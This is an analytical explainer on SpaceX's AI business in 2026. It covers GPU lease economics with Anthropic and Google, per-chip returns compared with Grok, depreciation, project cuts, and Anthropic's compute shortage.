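SpaceX told analysts in August that it aimed for a revenue run rate of $100 billion in December. A run rate projects current revenue over a full year, so the target requires about $8.3 billion in revenue that month. The finance chief presented the figure cautiously, but Musk interrupted to say it was "what we would achieve if we basically did nothing", according to The Next Web.

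Anthropic and Google will pay about $4.0 billion in December, or 48% of $8.3 billion. So if SpaceX hits its target without signing more leases, the claim that these two customers bring in more than half of its revenue will be slightly wrong, even after Anthropic starts paying the full fee. Reflection's $150 million would bring the leases' share to almost exactly half.

The target is ambitious, though. SpaceX's revenue from everyone except Anthropic averaged $3.2 billion a month in the third quarter. To reach $8.3 billion a month, SpaceX would need $4.3 billion from customers other than Anthropic and Google, about a third more than the third-quarter figure. Starlink and Cursor could plausibly supply about half the increase, and much of the rest might have to come from new leases. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) expected AI cloud services to remain the largest contributor to the $100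 billion.

Forecasts of this business have been poor, sometimes because they were too low. In the third quarter, the AI segment earned 17% more than the $6.47 billion analysts expected. An error of that size could easily change whether the leases are forecast to bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

### Could it already have been true in November?

Udinmwen wrote that SpaceX "now" makes more than half its money from the two customers, referring to November, which the published accounts don't cover. Google was due to be paying its full fee by then, and Anthropic's payments were rising. If they rose in a straight line from the third-quarter average of $1.68 billion a month to $3.1 billion in December, Anthropic paid about $2.7 billion in November.

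With Google's $920 million, that would bring the two customers' share of revenue to about 54% if nothing else had grown since the summer, or about 50% if Starlink and Cursor had grown at the rates used above. The claim may therefore have been true on the day it appeared, but no published figures supported it.

The fourth-quarter accounts may not show whether the leases bring in more than half of revenue either, because Anthropic was due to pay the full fee for only one of the three months. If its fee stayed at its summer level through October and November, the two customers would supply about 45% of the quarter's revenue, again allowing for growth at Starlink and Cursor. If SpaceX delivered most of the machines early, the figure could be as high as 52%. January to March 2027 will be the first quarter with the full fee in all three months.

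The fourth-quarter accounts should at least show whether Google is paying the amount set in its contract. At $920 million a month, Google would pay $2.76 billion over three months, which is more than a tenth of SpaceX's revenue unless the total exceeds $27.6 billion. SpaceX should therefore have to report a third large customer alongside Customer B and the government.

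## Does a chip earn more when rented out than when it runs Grok?

A chip currently earns far more when rented out. Google's contract price works out to about $8,360 a month per GPU. By a rough estimate, Grok brought in less than $1,800 a month in the third quarter for each GPU that SpaceX kept for itself. But a chip training a better model earns nothing until the model is finished, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much training SpaceX should do.

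Musk's instruction to judge success by revenue per GPU relies on opportunity cost, which is what the best alternative use of something would have brought in. SpaceX has already paid for its chips, so the cost of running Grok for an extra hour is mainly electricity plus any rent a customer would have paid for that hour. At the price in Google's lease, leaving 1,000 GPUs idle for a weekend costs about $550,000, and a week-long experiment on 10,000 GPUs costs about $19 million, whether or not the experiment works.

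This reasoning holds only if a customer wants the chip. SpaceX seems to have one, since Microsoft said in November that it would rent if capacity were available. The reasoning is also stronger for some of the chips than for all of them, because SpaceX would probably have to cut its price to rent them all out at once.

### Is Google paying the market price?

Google's fee of $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs works out to $11.46 per GPU-hour, based on the 730 hours in an average month. As The Next Web notes, the fee also covers CPUs and memory, and SpaceX has to pay for power and cooling out of it.

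The disclosed lease terms do not specify the chip. Google's capacity is mainly at Colossus 2, where SpaceX uses Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the best comparisons are the B200 and the newer B300. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rental prices for these and two older Hopper chips on 28 November. The table compares them with SpaceX's two large leases.

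| Chip or lease | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Google lease | $11.46 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | $10.85 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $9.52 |
| H200 (Hopper) | $6.88 |
| Anthropic lease, June terms (mixed chips) | $5.27 |
| H100 (Hopper) | $2.95 |

Google is paying 6% more than the going rate for a B300 and 20% more than the going rate for a B200. The extra components explain little of this premium, because an hourly rental normally includes a share of the server around the chip. A customer taking 110,000 GPUs for almost three years would usually expect a discount, but Google can leave after six months, and it wanted a large block of linked machines when few were available.

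If Google pays the $800 million a month that the *Times* reported and has all its chips, the price falls to $9.96, which is between the two Blackwell prices. Either way, Google is paying roughly the market rate.

Market prices for GPUs are uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that providers were advertising the H100 at a median of $3.53 in mid-October, 29% more than an index of transactions. Prices also move quickly. The H200's price rose 14.7% in the last week of November.

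Much cheaper offers exist. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 providers, has shown the GB300, the type Reflection AI rents from SpaceX, for as little as $4.31 an hour. It listed the older GB200 at $6.22. An older chip should not cost more than its successor, so these prices reflect which provider had a few machines to spare more than they reflect the price of 110,000 of them.

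### What does the chip cost SpaceX?

Nobody has published what SpaceX pays for each GPU, but Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion. That is roughly $59,000 for each of its 220,000 GPUs, including a share of the building.

Dividing spending by added capacity gives a rough cost per GPU at the newer sites. SpaceX had 0.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in the middle of 2025 and 1.7 at the end of September 2026. It spent $40 billion on AI assets in the first nine months of 2026. Tunguz, a venture investor, puts the figure for all of 2025 at $12.7 billion, but how much of that was spent in the second half is unknown. Depending on that share, SpaceX spent $31 million to $41 million per added megawatt. If a Blackwell GPU and its share of the cooling need about 2 kilowatts, each GPU cost $62,000 to $81,000. The true cost could be lower, because some of the money went on machines that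 are not running yet, or higher, because the spending figures exclude any machines SpaceX leases from others.

The next table assumes $80,000 and adds interest at 5.855%, the average rate that The Primer Desk (2026) calculates for the $25 billion of bonds SpaceX sold in June. Electricity is priced at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, and the allowance for staff and repairs is a guess.

| One GPU in the Google lease, per month | Chip lasts five years | Chip lasts three years |
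|---|---|---|
| Rent | $8,360 | $8,360 |
| Loss of value | $1,330 | $2,220 |
| Interest | $390 | $390 |
| Electricity | $150 | $150 |
| Staff, repairs and other costs | $350 | $350 |
| Left for SpaceX | $6,140 | $5,250 |

SpaceX would keep 73% of the rent if the chip lasts five years and 63% if it lasts three. The cost of electricity hardly affects the result, although the supply of electricity limits how many data centres SpaceX can open. The same method, using Colossus 1's cost, gives a margin of about 55% on Anthropic's June terms. This margin is lower because the rent was much lower, even though the chips were cheaper.

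On these assumptions, the Google lease repays the $80,000 in a little over ten months. Vested Finance's *SpaceX's big earnings reality check* reports that Musk said the AI investment could pay for itself in under a year. That is plausible at Google's price, provided each GPU cost less than about $94,000. At the average rate Anthropic was paying in June, a chip at Colossus 1 would take almost a year and a half to pay for itself. Google can first leave after six months of full rent, when SpaceX would have recovered about 60% of the $80,000.

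PitchBook, a research firm owned by Morningstar, gives a much more optimistic estimate. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* says an early draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and concludes that Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month. That cost almost certainly excludes the chips, since it is less than a tenth of what SpaceX has been spending per megawatt. The article calls it a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11 million, roughly the cost of a data centre without GPUs. The article also gives a payback period of 2.2 months at double the cost, which implies 1.1 months at the original cost, slightly more than the article claims.

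### Why is the segment's profit so small?

If SpaceX keeps more than half of the rent, the Super Intelligence segment ought to be very profitable. In the third quarter it earned $431 million from operations on revenue of $7.56 billion, a margin of 5.7%. That is still a big improvement on the first quarter, when it had an operating loss of $2.47 billion and no large lease had begun. The loss figure is from jmaietta, a website that reproduces the prospectus figures. The second-quarter figures are from SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026).

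| AI segment, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.82 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Costs | $3.29 billion | $3.82 billion | $7.13 billion |
| Operating result | -$2.47 billion | -$1.26 billion | +$0.43 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $7.7 billion | $15.83 billion | $16.44 billion |

Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $1.74 billion and costs by only $0.53 billion. The leases brought in $1.6 billion of that revenue, mostly from machines at Colossus 1 that SpaceX already owned and whose costs it was already recording. The operating result therefore improved by about 70 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. This is the best evidence in the accounts that renting out idle chips is very profitable.

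The next quarter was less impressive. Revenue rose by $5 billion but costs rose by $3.3 billion, so the operating result improved by only 34 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Costs now included those of Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, and SpaceX was also opening new data centres.

The rest of the segment is still losing a lot of money. The leases brought in roughly $5.5 billion to $5.9 billion in the third quarter. At margins of 55% to 70%, they earned between $3.0 billion and $4.1 billion. The segment as a whole earned $431 million, so Grok, X, Cursor and everything else must have lost between $2.6 billion and $3.7 billion.

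This is an estimate, because SpaceX does not report the leases' profit separately. If it is about right, renting out chips already earns more than Starlink's segment, which made $2.37 billion. The Information called selling computing power one of SpaceX's most lucrative businesses, which seems fair even though the segment that includes the leases reports a thin margin.

### How can SpaceX make a profit while cash pours out?

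The segment spent $16.44 billion on capital expenditure, more than twice its revenue, in the same quarter that it reported its $431 million profit. Both figures can be right because a data centre is a long-lived asset. The Primer Desk explains that an ordinary expense reduces profit at once, whereas the cost of a long-lived asset goes on the balance sheet and reduces profit gradually over the following years, as depreciation.

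If SpaceX writes off the $16.44 billion evenly over five years, profit falls by $822 million each quarter once the equipment is in use, although SpaceX has already paid the full amount. Equipment still waiting for power or cooling does not reduce profit yet.

Cash flow looks very different. In the second quarter, Peers reports, the whole company burned through $16 billion on revenue of $7.8 billion. Nobody has published the AI segment's cash burn for the third quarter, but adding depreciation and other non-cash costs back to operating income, then subtracting capital expenditure, gives an estimate. If the non-cash costs were about $3 billion, the segment spent about $13 billion more than it took in.

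SpaceX also publishes adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). This measure is particularly flattering for a company that buys chips, because it leaves out their cost. The AI segment's margin on this measure was about 45% in the second quarter. The newsletter Live in the Future points out that this looks better than the 35% to 37% operating margin of Amazon's cloud business until one subtracts depreciation. The AI segment's operating margin that quarter was minus 49%.

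Operating income is a better measure, but it still leaves out interest. According to The Primer Desk, SpaceX used the June bonds to repay a $20 billion loan that had replaced debt inherited with xAI. Interest on $20 billion at the bonds' average rate is about $293 million a quarter. If SpaceX charged that interest to the AI segment, the segment's third-quarter profit would fall by about two-thirds.

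### How long does an AI chip last?

The operating profit depends heavily on how long SpaceX assumes its equipment will last. Live in the Future uses five years, which it calls the industry standard, and calculates that the second quarter's spending alone would add about $3.17 billion a year in depreciation. The table applies different lifespans to all $40 billion that the segment spent in the first nine months of 2026.

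| Assumed life | Depreciation per quarter |
|---|---|
| Six years | $1.67 billion |
| Five years | $2.00 billion |
| Four years | $2.50 billion |
| Three years | $3.33 billion |

Depreciating the equipment over four years instead of five would add $500 million a quarter in expense, slightly more than the segment's third-quarter profit. The table overstates the effect somewhat, because buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips, and some of the $40 billion wasn't yet being depreciated in September. But an investor who thinks the chips will be obsolete in three years could reasonably regard the third-quarter profit as a loss.

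Rental prices suggest that a useful life of more than four years is reasonable for a chip while computing power is scarce. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and at $2.95 an hour it still earns about $2,150 a month, several times what it costs to run, so an owner would have no reason to switch it off.

However, the H100 earns only 27% as much as a B300. If today's Blackwell chips lose rental value at the same rate, one that rents for $11.46 now would bring in about $3.12 in four years. Spreading the cost evenly would then overstate profit in the early years, where SpaceX is now, and understate it in the later ones.

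The equipment's assumed life will matter less in early 2027 if both big customers stay. At full fees, Anthropic and Google will pay about $7 billion a quarter more than Anthropic alone paid in the third quarter. That increase exceeds the quarterly depreciation on all $40 billion of equipment, even if it lasts only three years. If the customers leave, SpaceX will still have to record the depreciation but will no longer receive their rent.

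### What does Grok earn per chip?

SpaceX publishes neither Grok's revenue nor the number of GPUs it uses, but the available figures set some limits.

The whole AI segment took in $818 million in the first quarter, including all advertising and subscription revenue from X. xAI had roughly 500,000 GPUs in the spring. If all of that revenue is credited to the chips, each GPU earned about $545 a month, a seventh of what Anthropic agreed to pay in May and a fifteenth of Google's price.

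Grok's own income was much smaller than that. Morningstar reports that, excluding X's advertising, the AI segment supplied 6.7% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or about $1.25 billion. That includes subscriptions to X, so it is consistent with Chkaiban's estimate in May that Grok was bringing in less than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, each of the 500,000 GPUs would have earned $167 a month, or 23 cents an hour.

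Grok's results had improved by the third quarter. Subtracting advertising, Cursor and the estimated rent from the segment's revenue leaves $0.5 billion to $0.93 billion for Grok and X subscriptions. The number of chips is less certain. If SpaceX had about 500,000 GPUs in the spring and leased 325,000 to Anthropic, it kept 175,000, and it has since installed more. With 175,000 GPUs, Grok and X subscriptions brought in between $960 and $1,780 per GPU each month. Even the higher figure is less than half of Anthropic's June rate and below the market rent of an H100.

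Grok's revenue per GPU has risen since the spring partly because SpaceX leased out hundreds of thousands of chips that Grok was barely using. SpaceX now divides Grok's income by fewer chips, so the figure would have risen even if Grok had gained no customers.

The comparison can also be made without guessing how many chips Grok uses. To earn as much per GPU as Google pays in rent, Grok would have to do all its training and answer all its users with at most 20,000 to 37,000 GPUs. Cursor's customers can use Grok there, so some of Cursor's income arguably belongs to Grok too. Adding all $608 million of that income raises the limit to about 61,000 GPUs. SpaceX almost certainly uses more than that for a model it wants to rank among the best in the world.

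A chip running Grok could earn enough if it were kept busy, but Grok has too little paying work. Grok 4.7 costs $6 per million output tokens. To bring in $11.46 an hour, a GPU would have to produce about 530 tokens a second, enough to serve seven or eight customers at a time at the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Grok 4.6. A large model runs on many linked chips, so one copy on a 72-GPU rack would need around 550 customers at all times, all paying the list price. Counting what they pay for input would lower that number. A popular model can attract that many, but most people who use Grok through X don't pay by the token.

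Nicolas Owens, the Morningstar analyst whom IT之家 quoted, is therefore right that SpaceX currently makes far more from leasing than from Grok. He was comparing total income, and the leases brought in at least six times as much as Grok in the third quarter. Leasing also appears to earn more per chip, though that difference is smaller and less certain. Udinmwen's headline, that renting "might be more profitable" than developing new AI, is too cautious about the present but perhaps about right for the longer term.

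### Is revenue per GPU the right test?

Revenue per GPU is a good measure for deciding what to do with a spare chip, but not for deciding how much to spend on training. Suppose SpaceX uses 100,000 GPUs for three months to build the next Grok. At Google's price, it gives up $2.5 billion in rent, and those chips earn nothing during that time. If the new model is good, the income comes later and is counted toward the chips that answer customers' questions.

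A manager who follows the measure strictly will always cut training first. This does limited damage to a company with a leading model, because its customers already bring in a lot per chip. A company that is behind has few paying customers, so it earns far more per chip by renting than by running its own model. It rents out more chips, trains less and falls further behind, which makes renting look even better. A series of such decisions, each sensible by this measure, would leave SpaceX unable to compete on AI models.

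Revenue per GPU also treats all GPUs alike. Each GPU leased to Google earns more than twice what one leased to Anthropic did under the June terms, but it probably cost more to buy. Google pays 10.5% of the estimated purchase price each month, and Anthropic paid 6.5%, a ratio of about 1.6. Turning away free users could also raise Grok's revenue per GPU, even though some of them might have paid later.

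Anthropic and Google presumably rent these chips because they expect to earn more from them than they pay. If they are right, the most valuable use of a GPU is to run a model that many people want to pay for, and SpaceX is accepting a smaller, safer share of that income because Grok isn't popular enough. But they may be wrong. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, while SpaceX's AI segment made a profit of $431 million. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in an interview reported by EconoTimes that the boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. If those businesses don't, the high rents will not last.

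Musk's warning that developers who cannot pay for their chips end up bankrupt or renting them out is a serious answer to the complaint about training. Any developer with a weak model can say the next version will bring in customers, and xAI had been in that position for some time. Its segment lost almost two dollars for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and three in the first quarter of 2026. Grok 4's lead in the summer of 2025 did not produce a big business.

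Waiting for a better model also costs money. Tunguz notes that SpaceX has data centres, a competitive model and millions of developers using Cursor, and asks whether it can keep raising cheap capital until its AI business catches up. When he wrote, after the second-quarter results, all the bonds SpaceX had sold in June were trading below their face value, so new lenders would have wanted a higher rate than the first ones accepted.

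Leasing some of the chips can also pay for training on the others. Google's rent comes to $2.76 billion a quarter, more than the AI business was losing before the leases began. SpaceX could use revenue per GPU to judge the chips that process customers' requests, and reserve a fixed number of chips for training so that engineers don't have to justify their use every week.

How many chips SpaceX should set aside for training depends on how much revenue a better Grok could bring in. Keeping 100,000 GPUs for training all year would mean giving up about $10 billion in rent at the price Google pays. Grok and X subscriptions bring in $2 billion to $3.7 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, so they would have to grow several times over to justify that. In the spring, Anthropic was on course for revenue of more than $40 billion a year. A quarter of that would cover the lost rent, though SpaceX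 would then need many more chips to serve the new customers.

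## Has SpaceX stopped trying to build leading AI models?

SpaceX is still trying to build leading AI models. It released three new versions of Grok between July and September 2026, moved engineers onto its main model, and appears to be keeping several hundred thousand GPUs for itself. But it has cut projects that Musk once promoted, and he expects only about a tenth of its computing power to go into training Grok.

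SpaceX could be following any of three plans. If it has stopped trying to build leading models, it will probably lease out the chips it trains on, let go of the people who build Grok and release new versions less often. If it is concentrating on fewer products, it will probably close side projects and move their staff to the main model, and Grok is likely to improve most at programming, which SpaceX has chosen as its focus. If it is using income from the leases to pay for a later attempt at a leading model, Grok may stall for a while, but SpaceX will probably keep buying newer chips and eventually use more of them for training.

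### The projects SpaceX cut

SpaceX's AI companions were animated characters, one of which, Ani, would undress on request. IT之家 reports that Musk had pushed for the project and that SpaceX closed it in September. Nobody has reported where its staff went. The closure does little harm to Grok as a frontier model, because the companions had little to do with the long computer tasks on which Grok trails its rivals.

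Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla, was closer to frontier research. The project aimed to train Grok to do a white-collar job, and the team first had it play the video games *Diablo* and *League of Legends* on its own. Games are a reasonable start because the model has to read a changing screen and decide what to click, as it would in an office. The team fell short of Musk's expectations. In the autumn SpaceX moved some of the project's resources elsewhere, and the Tesla engineers began working on Grok's core model and its programming ability, so a smaller version of Digital Optimus may still be running.

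The biggest reported staff cut came in November, when SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its video tool Grok Imagine, according to The Information. A few stayed to keep the tool running, and the public can still use it, according to 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* ("SpaceX reportedly cuts about 60 Grok Imagine staff"). People familiar with the matter said resources were now going mainly to programming tools and to Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks by itself. This helps explain why Mike Nicolls cited the unit's main business priorities in a memo justifying the change.

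The Imagine cut is the best evidence of retreat among the three, because SpaceX dismissed the affected staff instead of moving them to Grok. SpaceX also gave up on Musk's old ambition of having Grok make films. But it could give up on video and still compete on reasoning and programming, where Anthropic leads.

None of the reports shows that chips from these projects went to Anthropic or Google. The leases grew during the same months, but SpaceX was also installing hundreds of thousands of new GPUs, enough to explain the growth. The freed chips could equally be training Grok.

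### What SpaceX is still spending on

SpaceX's most expensive attempt to catch up is its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion, which equals about 19 months of Anthropic's rent at the full rate. Pearl writes that SpaceX bought Cursor to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic. Cursor could help Grok by recording which suggestions programmers keep and reject, which is valuable training material, and by giving SpaceX a place to sell Grok to professionals.

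SpaceX and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 together before the purchase closed, which is better evidence that SpaceX is still trying to build a leading model than the purchase itself. Programmers can use Cursor with other developers' models, so it could be a good business even if Grok were a poor model.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that the company had also discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups for training. She pointed out that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data it never had the right to sell. These were only discussions, but a company that was giving up on Grok would have little use for the records.

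SpaceX's models kept growing until at least September. The one that became Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the version it replaced, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). Musk said in July that Grok 4.6 would have 2 trillion, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) ("Musk: Grok 4.6 training enters its final stage"). Grok 4.7 started from an even larger model. SpaceX was keeping to the plan it had given investors before the listing. It had told them it would scale Grok to "multiple trillions of parameters", according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Larger models are not always better, but they usually cost more to train.

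All three versions came out after the Reflection lease, which had made some observers doubt Grok's future. In June, Saleem argued in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* that renting out Colossus 2 as well was good for SpaceX's finances but bad for Grok's competitiveness. The worry was reasonable, but Grok then had its best summer since 2025. Other model developers also consider leasing. In July, Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years (Fortune, 2026), and it was still releasing its own models.

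SpaceX's spending plans are harder to interpret. On the August results call, Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, named the areas he thought would bring the highest long-term returns: the Starship rocket, the next Starlink satellites and "AI compute infrastructure". He did not list Grok. In November SpaceX said it would invest $74 billion in Arizona and Texas, which is consistent with all three plans because data centres can serve either Grok or paying tenants.

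### How much computing power does Grok keep?

SpaceX has not published how it divides its chips between customers and its own models, but a post by Musk allows a rough estimate. On 25 September he wrote that Colossus 1 had 230,000 GPUs and Colossus 2 had 550,000, according to IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026) ("Musk shows off SpaceXAI's computing power"). He said SpaceX planned to switch on another 220,000 the following week, 220,000 in November and 220,000 in late December.

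| GPUs | Late September 2026 | End of 2026, if all arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 780,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Anthropic | at least 325,000 | 545,000 to 805,000 |
| Google | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Reflection AI | about 18,000 | about 18,000 |
| Left for SpaceX | at most 327,000 (42%) | 507,000 to 767,000 (35% to 53%) |

The September totals are fairly reliable, but the December total is only a plan. Musk's count for Colossus 1 is close to the "over 220,000" GPUs that SpaceX announced in May. At about 2 kilowatts each, 780,000 GPUs would need just under 1.6 gigawatts, and SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September.

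The customers' shares are much less certain. Google's comes from its contract, but Anthropic's September figure dates from the June prospectus and is too low. The extra rent Anthropic paid over the summer would cover about 50,000 more GPUs at the price Google pays, which would leave SpaceX with roughly 275,000. The December range for Anthropic and the figure for Reflection are also estimated from rent.

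Johnsen said in August that SpaceX had just contracted another $6.7 billion of cloud revenue over six months starting in October, but he did not name the customer. It is probably Anthropic, because the six months end in March 2027, when the second of Anthropic's non-cancellable periods also ends. In that case, the table already includes the deal. If the customer is another company, SpaceX would have about 130,000 fewer GPUs for itself and could end the year with as little as a quarter of the total.

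Even so, the number of chips that SpaceX keeps has probably risen from the roughly 175,000 it had left in the spring, because new machines have been arriving faster than customers have taken them. One would expect that number to fall if the company were giving up its training capacity.

In August, UBS analyst John Hodulik asked Musk how much of the computing capacity arriving in 2027 SpaceX would have to withhold from customers to train Grok. Musk replied that he expected the share used for training to fall over time, to "maybe 10%", according to the transcript published by SpaceX (2026). The rest would run finished models or be leased to customers. Musk offered the figure as a rough number for analysts' forecasts, not as a budget.

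Ten percent of SpaceX's computing power could still be more than its whole AI business had in the middle of 2025, when Grok led the field. The business had 0.4 gigawatts then. Musk expects between 5 and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, probably nearer 10, and a tenth of that is 0.5 to 1 gigawatt.

A frontier model has to beat other models, and SpaceX's rivals are adding chips too. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that, for complex reasoning, computing power is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". If that is right, every chip Anthropic rents makes it harder for SpaceX to build a leading model, even if Grok's own supply of chips is growing.

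The 10% figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate for December. A tenth of 1.44 million GPUs is 144,000. If SpaceX keeps at least 507,000, more than 360,000 would be left to answer questions from users of Grok and Cursor, which is a lot for a chatbot with few paying customers. Training may be getting more than 10% for now, or customers may have taken more chips than the published rents suggest. It is less likely that the chips are idle, because Microsoft was willing to rent in November if SpaceX had capacity available, and SpaceX seems to have had its own plans for the chips it kept.

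### Can SpaceX take the leased chips back?

Johnsen said in October that the contracts let SpaceX manage its capacity flexibly for its own training. The terms support this, since SpaceX can end the Anthropic and Google leases on 90 days' notice after the initial periods.

However, SpaceX would probably not get the first chips back until April 2027. In his 25 September post, Musk said that SpaceX could take the lead in AI in about six months if it kept up its momentum, which means by late March. The leased chips would return too late for that, so SpaceX has to meet the target with the chips it has not leased out.

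SpaceX would also lose about $4 billion a month in rent if it took back all the chips it leases out. It has shown no sign of wanting to do this, and every known change to the Anthropic lease has given Anthropic more capacity. The right to recall chips would let SpaceX try to build a leading model later, but so far the company has treated that right as a fallback.

### How have Musk's earlier targets turned out?

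SpaceX has usually released new models within a few weeks of the promised date, and it has been early with data centres.

| Target | Announced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-trillion-parameter model out by mid-June | Early June | Out on 8 July as Grok 4.5, about three weeks late |
| Grok 4.6 out "probably next week" | 4 August | Out on 12 August, on time |
| Grok 4.7 out in three or four weeks | 4 August | Out on 21 September, about three weeks late |
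| Over 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 | 4 August | About 2.2 gigawatts by the end of October |
| Grok 5 out before the end of 2026 | 4 August | Not out by early December |
| Grok in the lead in about six months | 25 September | Due in late March 2027 |

Three-week delays are ordinary in software and don't suggest that SpaceX was losing interest. Grok 5 is the more important test. Musk told analysts that its training would include all the data SpaceX has produced in nearly 25 years, and that this would make Grok "by far the best engineer". Nobody else has those records, and Grok 4.7 already beats its rivals in SpaceX's test of electrical engineering. But a model could excel at rocket engineering and still trail at writing software, so Grok 5 might succeed on Musk's terms without putting SpaceX in the lead overall.

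Musk is less reliable about the models' quality than about their release dates. He did guess correctly in July that Grok 4.6 might beat the Chinese model Kimi K3, though only just. On release day, he called it "objectively #1", which Terzo (2026), in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI*, took to mean intelligence, speed and cost together. But Artificial Analysis ranked it behind two Anthropic models. That same month, Musk gave his engineers' chat its unflattering name.

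Musk's target of leading within six months therefore deserves little weight as a forecast. He argued that SpaceX's AI business must be improving faster than rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because it is only three years old and they have had six to ten years. Grok did improve very quickly between April and August, but since the post, Anthropic and OpenAI have released new models and SpaceX has not. The target is better evidence that Musk still wants to lead, since rent from the computing leases gave him an easy excuse to stop promising it.

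### Retreat, focus or a later attempt?

The evidence best fits a plan to concentrate on fewer products. SpaceX cut a companion app and a video tool, moved engineers from an office-work project to the core model, and bought a programming company. Grok's scores do not yet show that the plan works, because Grok still trails Anthropic most on long computer tasks.

There is also a good case that SpaceX wants the rent to pay for a later attempt. One commentator, quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), said that renting out data centres helps in the short run but is not as good a business in the long run as having a great language model. If Musk agrees, he has a reason to use the rental income to build one. He has the money, newer chips are on the way, and he could get the leased ones back. But his own forecast for 2027 counts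 against this explanation, because he expects training to take a shrinking share of the company's chips, and a company preparing for a big attempt should expect that share to grow.

These two plans are compatible, since SpaceX could drop side projects now and still spend its lease income on a much larger Grok next year. A decision to stop building leading models is harder to reconcile with what the company did over the summer. The evidence for such a decision is mostly recent, namely the layoffs at Imagine and the eleven weeks without a new model after Grok 4.7.

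SpaceX could also stop building leading AI models without ever deciding to, if Grok 5 is delayed well into 2027 and the company keeps leasing its new chips to others under Musk's rule about revenue per GPU. The clearest sign of a different choice would be for SpaceX to forgo lease revenue and use a large batch of its newest chips to train its own models.

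## Why do Anthropic and Google rent from a competitor?

Anthropic and Google both needed more chips than they had, and SpaceX could supply them within weeks or months. Most other companies with that much computing power are also competitors. SpaceX has become a more important supplier to Anthropic than a list of its contracts suggests. It probably received about half of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter of 2026.

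### Demand outran Anthropic's plans

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had seen "80x growth per year in revenue and usage" in the first quarter, when it had planned for 10x, Axios reported. These must be annualised rates, because revenue in the first half of 2026 was only about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. At those rates, demand roughly tripled during the quarter, when Anthropic had planned for a rise of about 78%. By the end of March, demand was therefore about two-thirds higher than planned.

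Anthropic's sales announcements fit this. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by 6 April, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Anthropic's customers noticed the shortage. Runtime's *Anthropic's desperate search for compute* traces the surge in demand to Claude Opus 4.5, which made programming agents popular with businesses, and warns that Anthropic risked losing customers' goodwill through unreliable service, usage limits and rising prices. According to 凤凰网's *冲刺IPO之际 Anthropic据悉豪掷450亿美元锁定AI算力* (2026) ("Anthropic reportedly spends $45 billion to secure AI computing power"), Anthropic itself had acknowledged that demand was straining its systems and making Claude less reliable at busy times.

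When it announced the SpaceX lease on 6 May, Anthropic doubled how much most paying subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period. It also stopped lowering the limits at peak hours for its Pro and Max plans, and let developers send many more requests to its Opus models. All three changes took effect that day, although the SpaceX chips were due to arrive during the month. Anthropic attributed the changes to both the lease and its other recent computing deals.

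Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so doubling their limits helped Anthropic keep customers more than it raised revenue. But Anthropic lost a sale each time it turned away a request from a developer who pays by use. Businesses that pay this way brought in about 80% of its first-half revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

The shortage had not ended by November. Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, reports a survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. The survey overstates the chip shortage because, for all three products, it also counted people who had used up the allowance in their plan.

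### What is a quick delivery worth?

SpaceX promised more than 300 megawatts within the month. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) lists Anthropic's 2025 capacity as 1.4 gigawatts, so the promised power equaled more than a fifth of that. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company chose SpaceX for its speed, writing on X that "there's nobody better at quickly moving atoms" (quoted by Techopedia).

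New sites take much longer. In August, Anthropic agreed to rent about 460 megawatts from Nscale, a London cloud company, at a campus in West Virginia. Nscale expects to have that capacity running by the end of 2027, some 16 months after the deal. By 30 June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It had secured plenty of computing power for later years but was short of it in 2026.

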